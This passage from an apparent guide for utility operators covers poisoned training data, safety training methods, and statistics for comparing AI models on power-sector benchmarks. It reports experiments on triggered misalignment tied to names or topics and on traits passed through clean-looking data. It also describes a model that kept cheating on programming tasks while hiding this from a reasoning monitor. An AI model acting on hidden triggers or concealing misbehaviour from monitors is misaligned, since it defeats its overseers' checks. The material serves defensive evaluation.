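In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. When these recipes made up 20% of the training mixture, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Similarly, bad records from one pumping station might produce a model that misbehaves only when someone mentions that station. Nobody has tested this on utility records, but an operator can easily include station names in its tests.

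### How clean data can strengthen a poison

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German and were all addressed to a user called Michael. A second copy of the model never answered in German after training on 5,000 of these lists. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

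The effect was smaller with harmful behaviour. A model trained only on examples of cheating on a task gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given the instruction used with those examples, compared with 4.3% for the same model without this training. Mixing in clean examples raised the first figure to 15.7%, but the rate under an ordinary instruction hardly changed.

The likely explanation is that clean examples provide a contrast. If every list is addressed to Michael and comes from the German-speaking model, training cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the task. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that the new model picks up:

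*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n_p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n_c*))

Here *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises *L* to 0.76. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72% is not independent evidence for the formula.

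These experiments used small models and artificial data, and in earlier studies clean data either weakened a poison or made no difference, so the result is not a reason to avoid clean data. It does mean that an operator who trains a test model on one suspicious batch and sees nothing wrong has not shown that the batch is safe to add to the rest. The operator has to test a model trained on the full mixture.

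### What records, signatures and filters can catch

In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published joint guidance on protecting training data, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages infrastructure operators to review it. The guidance advises organisations to record where data came from and keep a log of changes that nobody can secretly alter. It also advises them to hash each dataset to detect tampering and to sign the original, and says anyone who revises the dataset should sign the new version. Organisations should also check data before importing it, and verify and validate the system again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model.

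As with model files, a signature shows that a record has not changed, not that it is true. If a technician wrote "sensor checked" without checking the sensor, the record is false even if its signature is valid. Knowing the record's origin is still useful because the company can then find all other records from the same technician or contractor.

For models trained by others, NSA suggests asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. A buyer should ask for this, but the certification would not cover poisoned data that the developer failed to find.

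Filters can remove duplicates, obvious errors and suspicious text. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that uses a language model to predict whether a dataset will cause emergent misalignment and flag the rows most likely to contribute. But a reviewer can't always see the problem in the text. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned when trained on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. An operator that uses a language model to write training examples should therefore record the model and its version.

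### Safety training before fine-tuning

Developers can also try to make safe behaviour last through later training. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The stage starts with 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary, each with a reference answer. For each prompt, the model being protected writes a short document covering the goal, relevant facts, constraints, possible consequences and best way to respond, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A larger model rejects poor examples, and the original model trains on the rest, about 200 million tokens in total.

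The idea is that refusing a harmful request and solving an ordinary problem both require working out what someone wants and what would happen next. The model learns to do both in the same format, instead of learning refusals separately.

The next test is the most relevant to a utility. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 general examples that contained no safety material, then tested them with harmful requests. Two of the comparison methods, Safety Pretraining and Alignment Pretraining, also introduce safety material before fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

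| Training before general fine-tuning | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety stage | 26.3 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Safety Pretraining | 37.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 28.0 | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| Safety mid-training | 11.2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

The models with safety mid-training also scored highest on general ability. The timing seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues used the same reasoning examples for ordinary fine-tuning of a 4-billion-weight model, 22.8% of harmful requests succeeded, no better than with standard examples. Using them for mid-training reduced this to 7.5%. The mix of prompts matters too. Training only on harmful prompts brought the success rate to zero, but the model then refused many harmless requests, and a water company, for example, could not use a model that refused to discuss chlorine.

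A utility's records would be a harder test. The fine-tuning examples had correct answers and followed the same reasoning format as the mid-training, whereas work orders are terse and sometimes wrong. The researchers did not test poisoned data, models above 8 billion weights, or whether the models made plausible mistakes about equipment. Their safety tests used harmful chat requests, and even the best model in the table complied with about one in 20.

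Most operators start from a finished assistant, so they would need a developer or industry body to add this stage earlier. The cost need not be prohibitive. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 200 million tokens takes roughly 10^19 arithmetic operations, which a small server can complete in less than a day. Generating and checking the examples would add to the cost.

### Training on trick questions

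In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Huawei trained models on trick questions, which they call "cunning data". For example, should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? A model may recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The researchers suspected that learning to see through misleading questions would also help a model recognise harmful requests disguised as innocent ones.

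The 72,000 examples came from a Chinese online forum, and most were unrelated to safety. During training, a frozen copy of the model receives each question along with an explanation of the trick. The model being trained receives only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves that model's probabilities for each next piece of text towards the frozen copy's. Some models also received conventional safety training on 5,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones on sensitive subjects.

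The results for Qwen3-8B, one of three models in the study, are typical. A separate model judged the responses to disguised harmful requests, and the first three columns give the percentage it rated unsafe or controversial.

| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Harmless requests refused (%) | Programming score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 34.3 | 77 | 65 | 4 | 74.4 |
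| Trick questions | 30.5 | 47 | 59 | 2 | 72.0 |
| Safety examples | 23.3 | 65 | 59 | 6 | 68.3 |
| Both | 14.2 | 41 | 50 | 8 | 68.9 |

Adding trick questions before safety training reduced bad responses by an average of 12 percentage points across the three models and three tests. Adding them to a stronger safety method reduced bad responses much less, from 17.4% to 15.1%, and two of the nine results got worse.

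Wang, Xu and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They did not give ordinary questions the same form of training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the tricks. They also did not test whether the benefit survives later fine-tuning on a company's own data. There is better evidence that the benefit of safety mid-training survives such fine-tuning.

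An operator can still use the idea in testing. Suppose a technician asks how to stop a chlorine alarm from sounding. A useful answer starts with why the alarm is sounding, instead of taking the question literally and explaining how to silence it.

### Fine-tuning on maintenance records

Suppose the water company wants to fine-tune a model on 20,000 old work orders to draft repair reports in the company's format. Engineers should first remove records of bad practice. If hundreds of entries read "alarm reset, no fault found", the model may learn to dismiss alarms. The company could keep only the repairs that lasted, for example those with no repeat visit within 30 days.

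Engineers should then compare the records by site, contractor and year. An odd pattern in one group matters even if the group is small, since the model could learn to behave differently whenever that site or contractor appears. Engineers should also remove names that the model does not need for its job from all the records.

Reading a random sample also helps. If 250 of the 20,000 records are bad, a sample of 300 has about a 98% chance of including at least one. If 250 of 2 million records were bad, the chance would be only about 4%. The reviewer also has to recognise the bad record, so experienced maintenance staff should read the sample. Once they have finished, the company should hash and sign the final dataset and keep it with the training settings and the original model.

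Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list safety regression tests among the defences against harmful fine-tuning. In such a test, the company gives the original and fine-tuned models the same questions under the same settings and looks for changes for the worse. Better repair reports would show only that the training had its intended effect, so the company should also compare:

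- answers to general questions about money, health and other people, where emergent misalignment would show
- the same questions laid out as work orders, with the names of different sites and contractors
- responses to dangerous requests, such as how to defeat the circuit that stops the chlorine pump, and to legitimate questions that merely sound dangerous
- answers to maintenance questions that contain a false assumption, such as a valve that the technician wrongly believes is closed

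The number of questions matters because the problem that remains after repair may be rare. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of cases, the rate that Dubiński and colleagues found after repair, there is about a 29% chance that 300 independent answers will include no bad ones. With 1,000 answers, the chance falls to about 2%. The company must also test the exact model it plans to install, because in another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the rate of an unwanted behaviour ranged from 0% to 90% between training runs that differed only in random starting values.

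If the fine-tuned model behaves worse, it is safer to return to the original model, find and remove the bad records, and train again than to train the worse model on good examples until its scores recover. The second approach may leave problems that the tests miss. Returning to the original model is easy with LoRA, the method used at Texas A&M, because the company can delete the correction.

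## Comparing models on electric power questions

An operator choosing between models has to find out which one answers questions about its industry most accurately. For electricity, the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has built a benchmark and updates the results online as it tests new models.

In July 2026, EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* reported that the top models do well on many standard questions but worse on expert-level ones. It also reported that they generally do better on multiple-choice questions than on short-answer ones, and that web search helps only slightly.

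EPRI found the same pattern in its first tests in 2025. Developers have since released newer models, so the scores are out of date, but they still show how a benchmark can mislead a buyer.

### What EPRI asked

The benchmark has more than 2,100 questions on 35 topics. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, 94 power-sector experts wrote the questions from public sources, including EPRI's own reports.

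EPRI gives a question a weight of 1 if an early-career engineer should be able to answer it, 2 if it needs an experienced engineer and 3 if it needs a specialist. If *w_i* is the weight of question *i*, and *s_i* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

score = Σ *w_i* *s_i* / Σ *w_i*

Suppose a model gets 95% of the easy questions right, 88% of the medium ones and 80% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its plain average is about 88%, but its weighted score is 85%.

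These weights depend on how difficult a question is, regardless of how dangerous a wrong answer would be. A question about whether an open circuit breaker proves a line is safe to touch would count once, because every apprentice should know that it doesn't. A question about the chemistry of ageing transformer oil might count three times.

EPRI Journal (2026) describes three phases of testing. In the first, models answered multiple-choice questions from memory. In the second, they answered the same questions with access to web search. For the third, EPRI rewrote a subset of the questions so that models had to write short answers, with and without web search. EPRI ran each model three times in each phase and reported the median score.

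### The model that came first and last

In the first multiple-choice test, leading models scored 83 to 86%, according to EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025). Two open-weight models, Llama 4 and gpt-oss, scored 80% and 76%. EPRI then put four models through all three phases, with these difficulty-weighted scores in per cent:

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
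|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88 | 88 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 88 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 88 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 88 | 63 |

A utility that looked only at the first column would have chosen xAI's Grok 4, which came last by 11 points on open-ended questions. The open-ended test is closer to real work because a technician does not give the model four answers to choose from. When the models could search the web, their multiple-choice scores did not distinguish them.

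Lucky guesses explain little of the drop. If each question had four options, a model that could answer 84% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 88%. Listed options also help a model recall a partly learned fact or check a calculation. The rewritten questions may also have been harder than the full set, so the fairest comparison would use multiple-choice scores on only those questions.

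The scores do not show why Grok 4's score fell so much further than the others. The model may have had less knowledge of the subject, relied on misleading web pages, or phrased correct answers in a way that the grading software rejected. A utility could find out by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong. A one-line instruction might fix the phrasing, but a lack of knowledge would be harder to fix.

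Behr (2025) reports in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* that GPT-5 scored 63% on the hardest open-ended questions, while the other models scored 46 to 59%. EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025) gives a wider range for top models on expert-level questions, 46 to 71%, perhaps because it includes results both with and without web search. It is hard to say whether 63% is a failure without scores from human engineers on the same questions, but it is too low for anyone to act on the answers without checking them.

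### How much of a difference is chance

If EPRI had written a different set of 2,100 questions, every model's score would have been slightly different. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. EPRI cites the method of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the questions as a random sample from all those the testers could have asked. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, then

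SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured score to 1.96 above it. If testers repeated the evaluation many times with new questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true score.

For GPT-5's 87% on 2,100 questions, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points and the interval is about 85.6 to 88.4%. (EPRI's difficulty weights would make it slightly wider.) The simplest way to compare two models is to combine their standard errors:

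SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For Grok 4 and GPT-5 on multiple choice, this gives 1.0 point. Grok 4's 1-point lead therefore has an interval from −1 to +3 points, so GPT-5 could easily be the better model. The top score also tends to overstate a model's ability, because luck helps decide which model comes first.

GPT-5's 15-point lead on open-ended questions is much harder to explain by chance. Even if EPRI had used only 100 questions in that phase, the interval would run from about 2 to 28 points. This gap, unlike the first, should have influenced a buyer's choice.

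EPRI's website also breaks down the results by topic, but the 2,100 questions cover 35 topics, an average of only 60 each. At a score of 80%, the standard error on 60 questions is about 5 points, so a lead of 6 or 7 points on one topic, such as transformers, is weak evidence that a model is better on that topic.

### Comparing the models question by question

Suppose a grid company gives two models the same 300 questions. Model A gets 243 right (81%) and model B gets 225 right (75%). If the company compares only the averages, the difference of 6 percentage points has a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 12.6, so the company cannot rule out that the models are equally good.

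It can learn more from the same answers by lining them up:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 210 | 33 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 42 |

The models were both right or both wrong on 252 questions, so these questions do not favour either. Of the other 48, only A was right on 33 and only B on 15. If the models were equally good, each of these 48 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

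To get an interval, the company gives each question a difference *d_i*, which is +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 otherwise. The standard error is then

SE_paired = √(Var(*d*)/*n*)

Here the standard error is 2.3 points, which gives an interval from 1.5 to 10.5 points. Model A is probably better after all, though perhaps not by much.

Pairing works because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likens an unpaired comparison to judging two students who sat different years' exams. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculated that two typical models would have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and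 also averaging many answers to each question reduced it to between 2 and 4.

A utility reading a published table usually has only the averages. It can then use Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the grid company's example, both are 2.3 points. Wang also wants benchmark owners to release results for each question. EPRI could do this by question number, without revealing the questions.

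### Repeated runs and related questions

Running a test three times, as EPRI does, shows how much a model's answers vary between runs, but not how much its score depends on which questions the testers chose. A model that always gave the same answers would get the same score all three times, but it could do much better or worse on another 300 questions. Wang criticises several well-known benchmarks for basing their error margins only on the variation between runs.

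For the same reason, three runs of 300 questions do not amount to 900 questions. The company should average each model's three answers to a question and then compare the 300 averages. Miller works out the benefit for a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to certain. With *K* answers per question, the variance (the square of the standard error) is multiplied by

(1 + 2/*K*)/3

Three answers per question reduce the variance by 44%, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than 67%. After a few runs, the company's time is better spent on new questions than on more repeats.

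Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to make the runs agree. In Miller's true-or-false example, this removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for a single answer at the normal temperature, and the company can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated runs.

Related questions can cause a bigger error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. Suppose the grid company took its 300 questions from 30 manuals, ten from each, and the differences between the models had a correlation of 0.2 within a manual. The standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7. The interval for Model A's lead would then run from −1.5 to 13.5, and the company could no longer be confident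 that A was better. Taking three questions from each of 100 manuals would have given a narrower interval.

### What a good score can hide

EPRI's experts used public sources for the questions, so many models have probably been trained on some of those documents. The benchmark can still test whether a model has learned public facts about power systems, but it doesn't show how well the model handles a utility's own procedures. It would be worse if the questions and answers themselves got into training data, because a new model could then score higher without having learned more about electricity. A utility should therefore keep its own test questions private, as CAISI does with some of its benchmarks.

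Grading is another source of error. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers almost perfectly, but judging a written answer is harder. EPRI grades automatically with Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and can ask experts to review high-stakes questions and unclear cases. If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a model that is right 70% of the time would score 64.5%.

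This would not change the ranking if the grader treated every model alike. But if it gave answers higher marks just for being long, for example, the model with the longest answers could rank first. A utility can check for such bias by having engineers mark 100 answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them, then comparing their marks with the grader's.

Average accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, who work in risk management at Spanish financial firms, suggest calculating an expected loss instead:

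*L* = Σ *p_i* *C_i*

Here *p_i* is the probability of each kind of response and *C_i* is its cost. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of questions, but each mistake only wastes $100 of an engineer's time. Another is wrong on 5% of questions. On 4% its mistakes also waste $100 of an engineer's time, but on the other 1% they cause $100,000 of damage to a transformer. The first model's mistakes cost an average of $10 per question and the second's cost $1,004, even though the second model is more accurate.

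The most damaging mistakes are often too rare to appear in a test, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge. A utility should therefore write extra questions about the mistakes it fears most and report those results separately so that they do not distort the average.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can answer the questions correctly. A model that can list the steps for isolating a power line might still carry them out in the wrong order if it controlled the switches. Testing for this requires having the model act, for example on a simulated grid.

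### EPRI's advice to utilities

EPRI Journal advises utilities to begin with uses where mistakes are easy to notice and do little harm, such as drafting and summarising, and to have experts review any work that affects safety, reliability or compliance. Microsoft Copilot drafted the article containing this advice from an EPRI publication, and an EPRI expert checked it.

The advice is sensible, but some of the recommended uses are riskier than they look. If a model leaves a cracked insulator out of its summary of a 40-page inspection report, nobody will notice without reading the full report, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

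EPRI also advises utilities to test search separately if they let a model search for information, because an average gain can hide failures. In the three-phase comparison, web search raised GPT-5's multiple-choice score by 1 point, which is 21 more right answers out of 2,100 if the difficulty weights are ignored. The search might have corrected 21 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 121 and spoiled 100. A utility can find out which by comparing the same model's answers to each question with and without search.

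### Trials with utilities and a model for the power industry

EPRI next plans to test AI assistants in the daily work of its member utilities and measure accuracy, trust and the effect on operations. Tuohy (2025) reported in *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* that EPRI's Open Power AI Consortium, a group of utilities, technology companies and researchers, had collected 260 possible uses for AI and planned to start developing the most important ones in January 2026.

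Trust is the hardest of these to interpret because more trust is not always better. If staff accept 95% of an assistant's answers and 90% of its answers are right, they are accepting some wrong ones. EPRI could learn more by recording how often staff reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

EPRI is also developing two AI products of its own. EPRI.AI is an assistant that retrieves passages from EPRI's research library, and the Energy DSM (domain-specific model) is a language model trained on power-sector data. NVIDIA announced in March 2025 that it was developing models of this kind with EPRI and the start-up Articul8. EPRI's *Work Groups* describes plans for open-source and proprietary versions, with training data that may include anonymised records and artificial examples. In July 2026, EPRI still described both products as forthcoming.

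EPRI intends to compare these products with general models to find out where specialised ones are worth having. Utilities need that comparison, but EPRI will have a conflict of interest. It runs the benchmark and wrote some of the reports behind the questions, and its assistant searches a library of EPRI's research. EPRI would therefore have an advantage on its own test, as would Atomic Canyon on its nuclear benchmark.

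In a fairer test, engineers who had not worked on EPRI's products would write the questions from utilities' unpublished documents. EPRI should also let a general model search the same library as its own assistant. If the Energy DSM still scored higher, utilities would have good evidence that its special training was the reason.

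## Choosing between models that score alike

Even a careful comparison may leave an operator with several models that score about the same. Treating them as interchangeable and taking the cheapest can be a mistake, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting values. The models in each group scored almost the same on ordinary tests, but some differed widely when conditions changed.

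### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 models to recognise objects in photographs. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated photographs.

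In another experiment, researchers pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions agreed closely with people's judgements, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then looked for gender stereotypes, such as rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between a version's ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on the stereotype much more than others.

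D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but have learned different things. They illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/*D*

where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is how long they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference between the two terms, so many pairs of values fit equally well. Forecasts based on different pairs matched the early counts but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

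The same thing could happen at the water plant. Suppose that in the company's records, the river is muddy on exactly the days it is warm. One model may learn to raise the chlorine dose when the water is warm, and another when it is muddy. Both would suggest the right doses for every day on record, but they would disagree during a cold, muddy flood.

### Evidence from recent language models

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. Three runs with the same data and settings scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The second model also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. They had already spent weeks building new training datasets to explain differences smaller than the gap between these identical runs. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs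 of each training recipe to confirm even their largest effect, of 6.3 points. A utility that fine-tunes one model with last year's work orders and one without them therefore learns very little if their scores differ by a few points.

Safety can vary too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models five times on each of two harmless datasets and gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending only on the random values. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that a model's pretraining run mostly determines which unsafe requests get past its safety training.

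Two models with the same average score can also get different questions right. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned copies of a model that both score 60% but agree on only 20% of their predictions. At a grid company, one copy might be weak on transformers and the other on circuit breakers.

Some of the evidence is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models and found that training was generally very consistent, with some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models from different runs become more alike again late in training, while the smallest never do. The large models that most operators buy may therefore vary less than these experiments suggest. However, Fehlauer and colleagues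 compared the probabilities that models gave to the next piece of text, so their findings may not extend to the advice models give during a flood.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) tested 15 models and found that two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Much more accurate models still gave inconsistent results between runs and were sensitive to rewording. Because of their date, the tests do not cover the newest models.

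An operator buying a finished model can't ask for 50 training runs, but it can test each candidate under changed conditions, using methods that D'Amour and colleagues describe. A water company could break down the results by site and season, because a good average can hide poor results in winter. It could change one detail of a question, such as the units, and check that the answer changes only as it should. It could also test with data from equipment not represented in the model's training data. D'Amour and colleagues found that ten models for detecting eye disease differed more in performance on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test. A plant that will replace its chlorine sensors next year should therefore test with readings from the new ones.

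### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a utility tests five models that would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. Each model gets its own 400 questions. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points, so some models will score above 80% and some below, purely by luck. The utility picks the highest. On average, that score will be

*p* + *m_k* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

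where *p* is the true accuracy, *n* is the number of questions and *m_k* is the average of the largest of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For five models *m_k* is about 1.16, so the winner scores about 82.3% on average. With 20 equally good models it would score about 83.7%. Nobody has cheated, but the utility will expect a better model than it gets.

Economists call this the winner's curse because it also affects auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

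To correct the score, the utility can give the winner 400 new questions. The winner's luck on the old questions does not carry over to the new ones, so its expected score is 80% again. The new score may still be off by a couple of points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The utility has to report the new score alone, because averaging it with the old one would leave half of the inflation in place.

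Giving every model the same questions, as in a paired comparison, reduces the inflation. If the random errors in the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the inflation would be multiplied by √0.5, falling from 2.3 points to 1.6. The inflation is also smaller when one model is clearly better than the rest. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that it builds up mainly while the models are still close and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead.

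### How large the inflation is in practice

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 14 public leaderboards. They randomly split each leaderboard's tasks in half, found the top model on one half and scored it on the other. Over many splits, the model's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points.

They also developed a correction that needs no new tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, the public test of software repairs, their program draws a random sample of 268 of the 500 tasks, with repeats allowed. It finds the model that scores highest on the sample and subtracts that model's score on all 500 tasks from its sample score. The program repeats this 5,000 times and multiplies the average difference by √(268/500), because luck affects scores less on the full test. In the half-and-half experiment, this kind of correction reduced the average error from 2.38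 points to 0.73.

On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%, a bigger change than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 entries in the leading group because the test could not reliably separate them. Across all the leaderboards, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It was largest on a test with only 50 tasks, about the size that many utilities' own tests will be, and 19 of the 81 models on that test shared the lead.

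An operator may not know how many models a vendor tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. The site let some developers withdraw scores they did not like. If 27 versions each had a true accuracy of 80% and each was tested on its own 400 questions, as in the example above, the best would score about 84%. An operator should ask how many versions the vendor tested, and rely on its own test questions if the vendor will not say.

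A fresh test removes the effect of luck, but it does not make the questions more like real use. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which the winner's predicted result is still far too good even with separate samples, because the model used to predict the results is wrong. A utility that tunes its system on a simulator with the wrong river chemistry could have the same problem, no matter how many new cases it generates with that simulator.

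### Rejecting failures or training them away

Suppose that 20% of candidate models have a serious flaw, such as a willingness to help staff defeat a protection circuit. A test catches 90% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The company can simply throw away every model that fails. It could also include the test in training, so that the model learns to pass. Suppose this cuts the test's catch rate to 20%. Out of 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

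| | Test used only to reject | Test also used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Flawed models that pass | 20 | 160 |
| Share of passing models that are flawed | 2.6% | 17.4% |

After the training, more models pass the test, but a passing model is almost seven times as likely to be flawed as before. That likelihood is now close to the 20% of models that were flawed to begin with, so the test is nearly useless.

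Training can have this effect because it makes whatever change raises the test score. That change might remove the flaw, or only the signs of it that the test detects. For example, if the test contains 200 wordings of a request about the protection circuit, the model may learn to refuse those and still help when the request is worded another way.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025), a post on the AI safety research site AI Alignment Forum, makes this argument with an example in which 10% of models are aligned. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. If developers discard every model that fails and try again with another training idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train models to pass the test, and the test is easy to fool, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near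 10%.

MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. The test works well on strangers in the street, but badly if a poster has announced the sentence and a prize of a million pounds, because anyone can look up the translation.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later post, describes an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. After training against the monitor, the model still cheated but no longer made it obvious in its reasoning. Singh and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar data rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They attribute such gains to models fitting the Arena rather than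 improving in general.

### When training on the test is worth it

MacDermott's claim that training against such a detector is "doomed" is too strong. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same site, points out that training may also reduce the number of flawed models. Both effects appear in Bayes' rule:

odds of a flaw after passing = odds before × P(pass | flawed) / P(pass | sound)

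In the example above, using the test only to reject models gives odds of 0.25 × 0.10/0.95, or about 0.026. Training on the test changes the fraction to 0.80/0.95, so training would give a better result only if it cut the share of flawed models from 20% to below about 3%. That is possible if the training teaches something general about protection circuits, but the company could not confirm it with the same test.

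An operator can get much of both benefits by using different tests for training and evaluation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours putting some measures of good behaviour into training and keeping others for evaluation. The main difficulty is that the two sets of tests may be too similar. If one engineer writes 400 questions and the company trains on half of them, the other half are not an independent check. A second engineer should write the reserved questions without seeing the first set.

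### How repeated rejection wears out a test

Rejecting models that fail the test is safer than training on it, but MacDermott's calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the developers know how many of their ideas work. Commenters objected that ideas from the same people tend to succeed or fail together. A water company's attempts would be even more alike, because if one model learns a dangerous habit from the company's maintenance records, every model fine-tuned on them may learn it too.

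Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, all of them flawed, and its test has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If one passes, the company would install a flawed model, and its engineers might feel reassured by how strict the test had been. After two or three failures, they should suspect the data instead of trying another set of random values.

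The test becomes unreliable sooner if the engineers learn from it. If they read the failed questions and add similar examples to the training data, they are training on the test by hand. Changing the instructions or the search settings until the score improves has a similar effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes what happens when people keep only the changes that seem to help. If each change really lowers accuracy by 2 points and the measurement has a standard error of 2 points, about 16% of the changes will look like improvements, with an average apparent gain of about 1 point. A team that tries enough changes can therefore make its system steadily worse while recording steady progress.

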